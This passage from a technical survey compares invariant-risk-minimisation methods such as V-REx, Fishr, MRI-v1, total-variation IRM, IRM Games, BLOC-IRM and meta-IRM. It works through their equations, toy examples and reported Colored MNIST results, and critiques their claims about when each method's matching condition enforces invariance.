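When the penalty is zero, the training risks are equal, so the risk is also the same in every extrapolated mixture of the training environments. In the two-bit example, the test environment, with colour noise of 0.9, is such a mixture, with weights of $-13$ on the training environment with noise 0.2 and 14 on the one with noise 0.25. A predictor with the same risk $R$ in both training environments therefore has a test risk of $14R - 13R = R$.

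This is what the IRMv1 penalty failed to guarantee. With the halved squared loss, the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.18 in both training environments, while scalar IRM's bad solution has risks of 0.1508 and 0.1673. Their V-REx objectives are

$$0.36 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.3181 + 0.0000684\,\beta,$$

so V-REx prefers the invariant predictor once $\beta$ exceeds about 613. (This uses the variance that divides by the number of environments. Dividing by one less would halve the threshold.)

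That comparison involves only two predictors, and others can do better at the same $\beta$. For predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the two training risks differ by $0.1\,w_2(1 - 0.8w_1)$, ignoring the sign. They are equal if the colour weight $w_2$ is zero or the digit weight $w_1$ is 1.25. With a digit weight of 1.25 the risk is at least 0.281, so among predictors with equal risks the invariant one is best. Minimising the objective for several values of $\beta$ shows how V-REx gets there:

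| $\beta$ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at colour noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| 613 | 0.737 | 0.179 | 0.257 |
| 10,000 | 0.795 | 0.046 | 0.195 |
| 100,000 | 0.800 | 0.006 | 0.182 |

Raising the weight of this penalty steadily reduces the reliance on colour in this problem, whereas raising the penalty weight in IRMv1 increased it. Sampling noise still gives the invariant predictor an expected penalty as large as the bad solution's true penalty when there are fewer than about 1,700 examples per environment.

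V-REx can correct a mistake of exact IRM. In the three-valued example of Kamath and colleagues, exact IRM can select $0.3X_2$, whose risk varies between environments, over $0.3X_1$, whose risk is constant. With training environments at $\theta = -0.1$ and $-0.05$, the V-REx objective is lower for $0.3X_1$ than for $0.3X_2$ once $\beta$ is above about 2,700.

### When the right predictor has unequal risks

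The three-variable regression reverses the result. A linear rule $v_1X_1 + v_2X_2$ has a risk of

$$\sigma^2\left[(1 - v_1 - v_2)^2 + (1 - v_2)^2\right] + v_2^2,$$

which is the same for two values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket is zero. That requires $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$, so the only linear rule with equal risks is $\hat{Y} = X_2$, which relies entirely on the effect of the label.

The causal rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20 because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments. The variance of these risks is 25, so even $\beta = 1$ raises the rule's objective from 30 to 55, while the pooled ERM rule's objective stays at about 1.875. At $\beta = 10{,}000$, the best rule is about $0.015X_1 + 0.985X_2$, which relies on $X_2$ even more than ERM does.

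V-REx does not distinguish between an environment whose risk is high because the model fits it badly and one whose risk is high because its labels are noisier. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report poor results for V-REx on the variants of Arjovsky and colleagues' regressions with changing noise, where IRM has the advantage.

Their theory excludes the problem by assuming that the inputs include all the causes of the label, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally hard to predict at every input. For a linear system, three environments per input are then enough, provided each fixes that input at a different value. If a predictor has the wrong coefficient on an input, its risk is a quadratic function of the value at which that input is fixed. (The proof takes the wrongly weighted input furthest downstream, so that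 the intervention does not affect the other errors.) A quadratic function can take the same value at most twice, so three equal risks rule out the error. For 100 inputs this means 300 interventions, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) considered the theory behind V-REx insufficient. They proposed a slightly different variance penalty and used their analysis to derive a rule for tuning its weight.

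The practical case for V-REx is strongest when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues built three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in how often the classes, particular digits or particular shades appeared. V-REx beat IRMv1 in all three. To check that poor settings did not explain this result, they also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRMv1 never beat chance, while V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three versions.

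### Equal gradient variances

Two environments can have the same risk for different reasons, so a richer statistic could catch more violations. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare how much the gradients of individual examples vary. Let $g_e^i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the network's weights, and $g_e$ the average gradient in environment $e$. With the square taken separately for each weight, the method computes

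$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e - 1}\sum_i \left(g_e^i - g_e\right)^2$$

and adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{E}_{tr}|}\sum_e \left\|v_e - \bar{v}\right\|^2,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the average of the $v_e$. A penalty of zero means that every weight's gradient has the same variance in each environment.

IRMv1 uses the mean of the derivative with respect to the head, while Fishr uses its variance. In the two-bit example, the mean is zero in both training environments for both the invariant predictor and the bad solution. The variance is 0.230 in both environments for the invariant predictor but differs between environments for the bad solution (0.091 and 0.109), so Fishr can distinguish the two predictors.

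Fishr is closely related to V-REx. For the logistic loss with labels 0 and 1 and a predicted probability $p$, the gradient is $p - y$ for the head's bias and $(p - y)z_j$ for the weight on feature $z_j$. If the average residual is zero, the variance of the bias gradient is the mean squared error, so matching this variance across environments matches a kind of risk. Matching the variances of the weight gradients also matches errors weighted by the size of each feature. Ramé and colleagues therefore describe Fishr in the head as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features.

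Ramé and colleagues' main argument concerns curvature, which measures how fast the risk rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Suppose a network is at a minimum in environments A and B, but the risk in B is 100 times as curved along one weight. A change to that weight that raises the risk by 0.01 in A then raises it by 1 in B. Solutions that look equivalent in A can therefore be very different in B. They argue that matching the curvatures removes such inconsistencies.

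Computing the full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, would be too expensive, so they approximate its diagonal in three steps:

1. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so the variance of the gradients equals their mean square.
2. That mean square, computed with the observed labels, approximates the same quantity computed with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. This is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.
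3. The Fisher information matrix approximates the Hessian.

Step 2 is the weakest step, and Ramé and colleagues concede that theory does not fully justify it, because it requires the predicted probabilities to approach the true ones. On Colored MNIST, the cosine similarity between the Hessian's diagonal and the gradient variances was above 0.9999 in the head and about 0.996 over all weights. Cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so these results are stronger evidence that the two have the same pattern across weights than that their values are similar in size. Still, training with Fishr cut the squared difference between the environments' Hessian diagonals from 0.29 to 0.00027, and the squared difference between their risks from 0.01 to 0.000004.

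Fishr needs a separate gradient for each example. Storing these for all the weights of a 50-layer ResNet took too much memory, so Ramé and colleagues used only the head in their larger experiments. For a dataset with seven classes, the head has 14,343 weights, and the penalty added 0.2% to memory use and 2.7% to training time. With 345 classes and 706,905 weights, it added 7.0% and 6.5%. Matching full covariance matrices for that head would take about $5 \times 10^{11}$ entries per environment. (The paper gives $5 \times 10^8$, apparently by mistake.)

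The restriction lowered accuracy only slightly on Colored MNIST, where Ramé and colleagues used the settings tuned for IRMv1. The last column gives accuracy on test digits without colour. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Training | Test | Greyscale test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 |
| Fishr, head only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
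| Fishr, all weights except the head | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 |

The network in the last row is probably not the most invariant, although Ramé and colleagues single it out as the best at test. A network that ignored colour would have about the same accuracy in all three columns. The last-row network does worst where colour agrees with the label and best where colour is reversed, which suggests that it has learned to use colour backwards. The other two Fishr networks are much closer to ignoring colour.

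Fishr, like V-REx, is vulnerable to noise that changes across environments. For the causal rule in the three-variable regression, the derivative with respect to a scalar head has a variance of $4\sigma^4$, which is 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other. Part of that difference would remain even if the noise in $Y$ were constant, because doubling the variance of $X_1$ doubles the variance of the gradient. Fishr can therefore penalise a change in the scale of a stable feature, even though that change does not affect the risk of the causal rule.

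### Matching outputs given the label

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reverses the conditioning in IRM. Instead of the mean label at each output, its reciprocal constraint, called MRI, requires the mean output at each label to be the same in every environment:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi \mid Y = y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[\Phi \mid Y = y]$$

The trainable version, MRI-v1, keeps only one consequence of this:

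$$\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[\Phi Y]$$

Like IRMv1, this condition needs only an average over the outputs in each environment, but for linear predictors it is linear in the coefficients. In the two-bit example it is $0.8w_1 + 0.6w_2 = 0.8w_1 + 0.5w_2$, which holds exactly when the colour weight is zero. The zero predictor and the invariant predictor both lie on this line, so training can move from one to the other without violating the constraint, whereas IRMv1 puts a barrier between them.

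The paper proves a guarantee for inputs that are a linear, reversible mixture of stable and spurious features. It requires three things:

- The distributions of the label and of the stable features are the same in every environment.
- There are more training environments than the $d_s$ spurious dimensions.
- The average products of the spurious features with the label differ between environments in $d_s$ independent directions.

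The stable features then contribute equally to $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$ in every environment, so the spurious contribution must also be constant. Since the differences are independent, the spurious coefficients must be zero. The theorem does not assume Gaussian features or equal variances. For instance, it rules out the output $2.41z_c + z_s$, which satisfied the IRM constraint in two environments because changes in the spurious feature's mean and variance cancelled. The average product of this output with the label is 3.41 in one environment and 3.91 in the other.

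Like IRM, the constraint can fail to exclude spurious features when there are too few environments. Suppose two spurious features have average products with the label of $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ across two environments. Their sum satisfies the constraint because its average product with the label is 3 in both. A network that memorises labels of $-1$ and $+1$ also satisfies it, because its average product with the label is 1 in every environment.

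The requirement that the stable features keep their distribution is more restrictive than it looks. In the three-variable regression,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] = \sigma^2(v_1 + 2v_2),$$

so the constraint allows only rules with $v_1 = -2v_2$. This excludes $\hat{Y} = X_1$, and of the rules that remain, the one with the lowest training risk is $\hat{Y} = 0$. The causal relation is intact, but the variance of $X_1$ has doubled, and that is enough to make the method discard it.

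MRI-v1 did well in the paper's image experiments, which avoid such shifts. On the version of Colored MNIST with little label noise, its test risk was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.24 for a network trained on data in which colour was uninformative. MRI-v1 and IRMv1 had similar accuracy, at 90% and 91%.

The benefit largely disappeared on photographs. The paper used two classes each from VLCS and Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife-camera images. On VLCS, MRI-v1 had a lower test risk than ERM (0.64 versus 0.92) but also lower accuracy (71% versus 75%). On Terra Incognita, ERM reached 39% accuracy and MRI-v1 36%, both worse than guessing between two classes. The paper attributes these results to too little overlap between the training and test images.

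These experiments mostly enforced the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier for each condition to the usual squared penalty. After every step, the multiplier grows by an amount that depends on the remaining violation, so enforcement strengthens during training and the fixed penalty weight can stay small. This helped IRMv1 more than MRI-v1. With a fixed penalty of 10,000, IRMv1 often ended at the zero predictor, but with multipliers its test accuracy on the original Colored MNIST rose from 23% to 66%.

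### Total variation and a learned penalty weight

A more recent method, from *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024), makes the penalty weight trainable. The paper relates IRM to total variation, a measure of how much a function changes across its domain. For a smooth function $f$, total variation is $\int|\nabla f|$. Image processing uses it to remove noise while keeping sharp edges.

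Lai and Wang connect IRMv1 to total variation by treating the head as a function of the environment and the IRMv1 penalty as an average of $|\nabla_w R|^2$ over the resulting heads. They call this a total-variation model of type $\ell_2$ because it squares the gradient. V-REx is related, since its variance penalty also measures how much the risk changes.

The reading depends on several conditions, including that the environment affects the risk only through the head, not the representation. Lai and Wang consider this condition reasonable because they intend to learn an invariant representation. But the representation is not yet invariant during training, so they are assuming much of the result.

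Their proposal is to average the size of the gradient before squaring:

$$\min_\Phi \; \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\right]\right)^2$$

Lai and Wang's motivation is a property of ordinary total variation. A function that rises from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1 whether it climbs gradually or jumps. The integral of its squared gradient, however, is 1 for a ramp of width 1, 10 for a ramp of width 0.1, and infinite for a jump. Penalising total variation therefore allows functions made of flat pieces with sharp steps, and Lai and Wang hope for a risk that stays flat as the environment changes.

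With a finite number of environments, however, both penalties are zero exactly when a predictor has a zero gradient in every environment. Both are therefore zero for the bad two-bit solution. The new penalty differs only in how it combines nonzero gradients across environments. It has the same value for gradients of 0.2 and 0 as for gradients of 0.1 and 0.1, whereas the average squared gradient is twice as large for the first pair.

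Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, replace the constant $\lambda$ with a second network. Its input is the list of all the weights in $\Phi$, its own parameters are $\Psi$, and its output is the penalty weight. The two networks have opposite goals:

$$\min_\Phi \max_\Psi \; \mathbb{E}_w[R(w \circ \Phi)] + \lambda(\Psi, \Phi)\left(\mathbb{E}_w\left[|\nabla_w R(w \circ \Phi)|\right]\right)^2$$

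Training uses a primal-dual method, which alternates between changing $\Phi$ to lower the objective and changing $\Psi$ to raise it. The step for $\Psi$ is proportional to the current penalty, so the weight keeps rising while the gradients are large and settles as they approach zero. If the weight had no limit, the penalty for any violation would grow to infinity, which would restore scalar IRM's hard constraint and its bad solutions. The paper's theory avoids this by assuming bounded parameters.

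The paper's convergence theorem is weaker than its name implies. It limits the length of step $k$ to $1/k^p$, with $p > 1$. These limits have a finite sum, so the parameters must converge, whether or not they reach a solution. With $p = 2$, for example, they can never move more than about 1.65 from where they started.

The second network can also be large. When it regulates a ResNet-18, its first layer alone has about 358 million weights, 32 times as many as the whole ResNet-18.

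Wang and colleagues report improvements in every comparison where the environments are known. The table gives percentage test accuracy averaged over ten runs, except for house prices, where it gives the mean squared error.

| Dataset | IRM | IRM, learned weight | Total variation ($\ell_1$) | Total variation ($\ell_1$), learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 86.7 | 89.0 | 87.1 | 89.4 |
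| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 76.3 | 77.9 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Land cover from satellite data | 64.7 | 67.1 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| Income from census data | 82.6 | 83.7 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| House prices (error) | 0.459 | 0.355 | 0.401 | 0.338 |

Accuracy improves by 1.1 to 2.5 points. These gains are about as large as the variation between runs, but they are consistent. None of the comparisons includes ERM, so they do not show that the method beats ordinary training. They also do not show whether the weight has to depend on the representation or whether a weight that just rises during training would work as well.

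The evidence for the $\ell_1$ penalty itself is mixed. Wang and colleagues also tested versions that infer the environments from side information such as time or location. With a constant weight, the $\ell_1$ version was worse than the squared one on six of seven datasets. Some of the largest gains from learning the weight, up to 8 points, came on NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts. The NICO test images were a random fifth of each context, so the experiment did not test new environments.

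### Which shifts each penalty can handle

The choice between these methods depends on what changes between the environments besides the spurious correlation. Total-variation IRM, like IRMv1, pushes each environment's gradient towards zero rather than matching a statistic directly.

| Method | Quantity matched | When matching is right | Shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Risk | The stable predictor is equally accurate in every environment | Label noise that differs between environments |
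| Fishr | Variance of per-example gradients | Errors and stable features have the same spread in every environment | Changes in label noise or in the scale of stable features |
| MRI-v1 | Average product of output and label | The label and the stable features keep their distributions | Changes in how often labels or stable feature values occur |
| Total-variation IRM | Gradient with respect to the head, with a target of zero | A zero gradient means that no other head would do better | Changes in a spurious correlation for which errors of opposite sign cancel in every environment |

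## Methods that keep the inner optimisation

Matching a statistic across environments may not enforce invariance, depending on what else changes between them. Other methods instead keep fitting a head to each environment during training and adjust the representation in response. This brings back two difficulties that IRMv1 avoids by fixing the head at 1. The best head changes with the representation, so training needs the derivative of that change. Each environment also has its own best head, but IRM requires a single head that is best in all of them.

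### How the best head moves with the representation

Let $\theta$ be the weights of the representation and $w^e(\theta)$ the best head on it in environment $e$. At this head, the gradient of the risk with respect to the head is zero:

$$\nabla_w R^e(w^e(\theta), \theta) = 0$$

This holds for every $\theta$, so we can differentiate it with respect to $\theta$. The representation affects the gradient directly and through the head, which gives two terms:

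$$\nabla^2_{ww}R^e\,\frac{dw^e}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{w\theta}R^e = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dw^e}{d\theta} = -\left(\nabla^2_{ww}R^e\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{w\theta}R^e.$$

This is the implicit gradient. It needs no formula for the best head, only the condition that the head is optimal. An outer objective $F$ that uses this head then has the total derivative

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{dw^e}{d\theta}\right)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial w}.$$

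The matrix to invert is the Hessian of the risk with respect to the head. The head of a standard 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 output classes, so it has about 2 million weights and the Hessian has about $4 \times 10^{12}$ entries. Storing it would take about 17 terabytes for each environment, and solving the equations directly would take about $3 \times 10^{18}$ operations at each training step.

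Iterative methods such as conjugate gradients avoid storing the Hessian because they use only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much compute as a few gradients. But the Hessian must still be invertible, and in a softmax classifier it isn't, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss therefore has no curvature in 2,048 directions. Weight decay on the head fixes this but slightly changes the inner problem.

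The three-variable regression shows a more serious problem. With the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, the best coefficient on the second feature in the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ is $0.909/c$, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is $-0.909/c^2$. This derivative is $-0.909$ at $c = 1$ and about $-9{,}100$ at $c = 0.01$. At $c = 0$, which is the invariant representation, the Hessian is singular and the implicit gradient does not exist.

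### Unrolling a few gradient steps

The usual substitute is unrolling. Training starts from some head $w_0$, takes $K$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on the inner risk, and differentiates through those steps as if they were extra layers of the network. If the inner risk is quadratic with curvature $h$ in some direction, and $w_0$ does not depend on $\theta$, the unrolled derivative in that direction is the true one multiplied by

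$$1 - (1 - \alpha h)^K.$$

| $\alpha h$ | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Unrolling therefore underestimates the head's response, most of all for features with little variation. Starting from the previous step's head instead of a fresh one brings the head close to optimal but does not correct the derivative, because the calculation still treats the starting head as a constant.

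Unrolling more inner steps takes more memory, so *From Data to Rewards* (2025), a paper on two-level formulations of maximum-likelihood training, uses implicit gradients instead. For the linear head above, each stored copy of the weights takes about 8 megabytes, so 100 steps would take 0.8 gigabytes per environment. Unrolling would need much more memory if the inner steps updated the whole network.

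Neither technique applies directly to the exact IRM problem. With $E$ environments and $d$ head weights, a shared optimal head must satisfy $Ed$ equations in $d$ unknowns, so most representations have no such head to differentiate. Practical methods therefore fit a head to each environment and then combine or compare the results.

### IRM Games

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each environment its own head and predict with the average of all the heads. Each environment's head has to minimise that environment's risk while the others stay fixed:

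$$w^e \in \arg\min_{v}\; R^e\left(\frac{1}{E}\Big[v + \sum_{q \neq e} w^q\Big] \circ \Phi\right)$$

A set of heads that satisfies this for every $e$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that changing only one environment's head cannot lower that environment's risk. By the main theorem, the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed heads are also allowed. Under this condition, setting the head of environment $e$ to $Ev - \sum_{q \neq e} w^q$ turns the average into any chosen allowed head $v$. So if some $v$ had a lower risk in that environment than the current average, the heads would not be in equilibrium.

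Linear heads meet the condition. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* points out that the game also removes IRMv1's restriction to linear heads. Neural-network heads, however, meet the condition only approximately, because representing the sum of two networks with 100 hidden units each generally takes a network with 200.

The theorem also does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Suppose the only feature is the colour bit of Colored MNIST, whose best coefficient under squared loss is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. If training optimises each environment's head in turn, the average of the two heads alternates between 0.8 and 0.6, and in every round the heads move another 0.4 in opposite directions.

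Ahuja and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for linear heads if the loss is convex and the heads come from a closed, bounded and convex set. At an equilibrium where every head lies strictly inside the bounds, the averaged predictor is invariant among linear predictors. In the colour example with a limit of 5, the heads end at 5 and $-3.8$. Their average is 0.6, so the predictor still relies on colour and is not invariant. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) adds convergence guarantees for linear regression.

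Training uses best-response dynamics, updating each environment's head in turn with a gradient step. One version fixes the representation to the raw input, so the whole network acts as the head. The other also trains a representation, by taking gradient steps on the total risk with the heads held fixed. These steps use the ordinary ERM gradient, which has no term for how the heads would change in response to the representation, so the update does not favour a representation on which an equilibrium exists.

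Training did not settle in the experiments. On Colored FashionMNIST, training accuracy oscillated between about 88% and 75%. The averaged predictor was strongly correlated with colour when accuracy was high and almost uncorrelated with it when accuracy was low. Ahuja and colleagues explain that when the averaged predictor relies on colour, the remaining errors come from images whose colour is misleading. One environment's update then reduces the reliance on colour, and the other environment's update restores it.

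They stopped training in the low state, using an accuracy threshold that they chose by looking at the training curve. The reported predictor is therefore one phase of a cycle, and the equilibrium theorem does not apply to it. Test accuracy over ten runs was as follows (in per cent):

| Dataset | ERM | Game, fixed representation | Game, trained representation | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 10.5 ± 0.7 | 59.9 ± 2.7 | 49.1 ± 3.4 | 62.8 ± 9.6 |
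| Colored FashionMNIST | 22.5 ± 0.7 | 69.3 ± 5.8 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 55.3 ± 12.4 |
| Coloured shapes | 10.0 ± 0.0 | 48.6 ± 3.1 | 50.0 ± 0.2 | 51.8 ± 6.0 |
| FashionMNIST with noise patches | 20.1 ± 8.1 | 62.0 ± 2.0 | 61.5 ± 0.5 | 63.9 ± 11.0 |

The game's results varied less between runs than IRMv1's, but its average accuracy was higher on only one of the four datasets. All the tasks have two classes, so several of these results are no better than guessing. On the last dataset, the version with a fixed representation was 51.5% accurate in training and 62.0% accurate at test, which suggests it had learned to use the patches in reverse.

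Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on Colored MNIST with full-batch training. The game was more accurate than IRMv1 and Fishr at the usual test colour noise of 0.9, but less accurate than both below 0.4. Its accuracy gap was 8.8 points, compared with 3.4 for IRMv1. With small batches, its gap fell to 1.7 points, slightly below IRMv1's 2.0.

### Averaging the heads in BLOC-IRM

Zhang and colleagues wanted a single head rather than an ensemble whose members can disagree. In their method, BLOC-IRM, each environment minimises its own risk separately, and the outer problem uses the average of the resulting heads:

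$$\min_\theta \sum_e R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_w R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi)\right\|^2, \qquad \bar{w}(\theta) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e w^e(\theta)$$

The inner problems are now separate, so the implicit gradient of $\bar{w}$ is simply the average of the environments' implicit gradients.

Averaging alone does not give an invariant predictor. In the three-variable regression with both features, the best heads for the two environments are $(0.091, 0.909)$ and $(0.048, 0.952)$. Their average, $(0.069, 0.931)$, is optimal in neither environment. Its total training risk is 1.876, almost the same as the pooled ERM rule's 1.875 and far below the invariant predictor's 30. Minimising the risk of the averaged head would therefore keep the spurious feature.

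The squared-gradient penalty from IRMv0, used in the outer problem with a weight of 1,000,000, has to prevent this. Without it, the squared gradients stayed high in both Colored MNIST environments throughout training, and with it they fell quickly.

The experiments unroll only one inner step, and this removes most of the difference from ordinary training. After each step, the algorithm resets every environment's head to the average, so all of them start the next step from the same $w$. With plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$, averaging the updated heads gives

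$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_e\left(w - \eta\,\nabla_w R^e\right) = w - \eta\,\nabla_w\left(\frac{1}{E}\sum_e R^e\right),$$

which is one ERM step on the head. (On Colored MNIST, each head had its own adaptive optimiser, so the match is only approximate there.) BLOC-IRM thus differs from IRMv0 in two ways: the penalty does not train the head directly, and the representation's gradient includes the head's response to one small step. Solving the inner problems to completion would be a different algorithm, which these experiments did not test.

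With a linear head and a single output, the penalty also has the same weakness as scalar IRM. The non-invariant predictor in the two-bit problem has a zero gradient in both environments, so BLOC-IRM would not penalise it. Zhang and colleagues trained networks at the same noise levels (0.1 for labels, 0.2 and 0.25 for colour). BLOC-IRM had an accuracy gap of 11.0 points, compared with 13.8 for ERM and 27.7 for IRMv1, but a predictor that ignored colour would have almost no gap.

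Replacing the squared gradient with the V-REx penalty lowered average accuracy on the original Colored MNIST from 69.5% to 62.7%. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the squared gradient is essential. But V-REx alone reached 68.4% in the same study, so poor tuning of the combination could also explain the drop.

### Testing one environment's update on another

Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, compare environments instead of averaging their heads. Their method, meta-IRM, adapts the model to one environment and measures its risk in another. It builds on model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a network so that a few gradient steps adapt it well to a new task:

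$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla R^{e_i}(\theta), \qquad \min_\theta \; \sum_i\sum_{j \neq i} R^{e_j}(\theta_i') + \lambda\,\sigma$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the network's weights, including the head, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the risks in the sum. The final predictor uses $\theta$ without adaptation at test time. Bae and colleagues argue that the method keeps IRM's two-level structure because the inner step mostly changes the last layer, and their measurements near the end of training support this.

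Their further claim, that meta-IRM solves the original problem without simplifying it, is much harder to accept. For a small step,

$$R^{e_j}(\theta_i') \approx R^{e_j}(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla R^{e_j}(\theta)^\top \nabla R^{e_i}(\theta).$$

The objective therefore rewards gradients that point the same way in different environments, whereas the IRM constraint requires the gradient with respect to the head to be zero in each environment.

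The expansion does explain why the environments in the two levels must differ. If both levels use the same environment, the extra term becomes $-\alpha\|\nabla R^{e_i}\|^2$, which rewards large gradients and contains no comparison. Bae and colleagues tested this and other changes on Colored MNIST:

| Version | Accuracy at colour noise 0.1 (%) | Accuracy at colour noise 0.9 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.9 ± 0.9 | 70.4 ± 0.9 |
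| No standard-deviation term | 73.0 ± 0.8 | 64.2 ± 3.2 |
| Second derivatives ignored | 62.6 ± 5.5 | 59.1 ± 6.3 |
| Same environment in both levels | 89.3 ± 1.6 | 13.6 ± 6.6 |

Ignoring second derivatives makes training cheaper, but for small steps and two environments it halves the term that aligns the gradients.

When Bae and colleagues halved the training set to 12,500 images per environment, meta-IRM's test accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 61.3% for V-REx and 58.5% for IRMv1. With ten classes and the full dataset, meta-IRM reached 73.4%, while Choe and colleagues had reported 58.6% for IRMv1.

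Bae and colleagues added a patch of noise whose position depended on the label, to test more spurious features than the training environments could rule out. In one training environment the colour was wrong 10% of the time and the patch 20%, and in the other these rates were reversed. At test time both were wrong 90% of the time. IRMv1 failed this test, and they present the failure as a limitation of its linear head.

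Exact IRM would fail too, however. The number of spurious features that point to a given label has the same relation to the label in both training environments, because swapping colour and patch turns one environment into the other. A predictor can therefore follow colour and patch when they agree, use the digit when they disagree, and still satisfy the exact constraint. The table compares this rule, assuming perfect digit recognition, with the reported accuracies (in per cent):

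| Noise in colour and patch | Rule that exact IRM allows | IRMv1 | Meta-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.5 | 93.5 | 58.1 |
| 0.2 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 56.8 |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 13.4 | 54.5 |

IRMv1 behaves almost exactly as this rule predicts, so the failure comes from having too few environments. Meta-IRM avoided this failure without solving the IRM problem any better. Its test accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had learned little about the digit. Early stopping may have contributed, because it ended training once the validation losses in the two environments were similar, and they are also similar in a network that has learned very little.

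All the networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer. On a sentiment task with misleading punctuation, meta-IRM and IRMv1 performed about equally well when the labels were noisy (62.2% and 62.0%), but meta-IRM did better without label noise (73.0% against 67.4%).

### Multipliers and environments that arrive in sequence

Alesiani and colleagues start from the form of IRM in which the head's gradient must be zero in every environment. They give each environment a copy $w_e$ of the shared head $w$ and impose two conditions, $w_e = w$ and $\nabla_w R^e(w_e \circ \Phi) = 0$. To enforce them, they use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into smaller ones and keeps a running total of each constraint's violations. One round has three steps:

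1. For each environment, change $w_e$ to lower the sum of three terms: the environment's risk, a penalty on the squared length of $w_e - w + u_e$, and a penalty on the squared length of $g_e + v_e$, where $g_e$ is the gradient of the risk with respect to the head at $w_e$.
2. Set $w$ to the average of $w_e + u_e$.
3. Add $w_e - w$ to $u_e$, and add $g_e$ to $v_e$.

The running totals $u_e$ and $v_e$ act like the multipliers in the augmented Lagrangian of the MRI-v1 experiments. The first step can run in parallel across environments.

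This method comes closest to imposing the original constraint, but imposes it only on the head. The outer loop updates the representation using gradient steps on the total risk alone, as in the game. If the representation contains a spurious feature and no shared head is optimal, the multipliers keep growing, but their growth does not push the representation to drop the feature. Alesiani and colleagues state that no general convergence result covers the problem.

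On a version of the three-variable regression with four-dimensional variables, the solver reduced IRMv1's error from 0.280 to 0.183 for the causal variables and from 0.290 to 0.184 for the non-causal ones.

They are mainly interested in environments that arrive one after another, such as hospitals that contribute records in turn. The earlier data may no longer be available, which would rule out computing a penalty over all environments at once. They replace the weights with probability distributions, and the distribution learned from one environment becomes the prior for the next. A penalty on the distance from the prior discourages the model from discarding what it learned earlier. In the ADMM version, each new head is also averaged with the one from the previous environment.

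The results are weak. With two MNIST environments in sequence, the best of the eleven methods reached 46.0% test accuracy. Alesiani and colleagues interpret accuracy above 45% as a sign that the model does not rely only on colour, but guessing would give 50%. With ten environments, the best result fell to 31.0%. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on 1,000 examples per environment, and chose settings by performance on the test environment.

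### The size of the networks and the route to the representation

The methods differ most in whether the representation receives any signal about the constraint:

| Method | Signal that reaches the representation | Largest network in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| IRM Games | Total risk | ResNet-18, in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues |
| BLOC-IRM | Total risk and squared gradients, through one head step | ResNet-18 |
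| Meta-IRM | Risk in one environment after a step on another | One hidden layer |
| ADMM | Total risk | Two hidden layers of 100 units |

Later work also trained language models with a separate head for each environment. But when Zhang and colleagues widened the layers of their Colored MNIST networks beyond 390 units, almost every method lost accuracy, including BLOC-IRM, although it was among the three that held up best. A network that memorises its training data satisfies even the exact constraint, so keeping the inner optimisation does not prevent memorisation.

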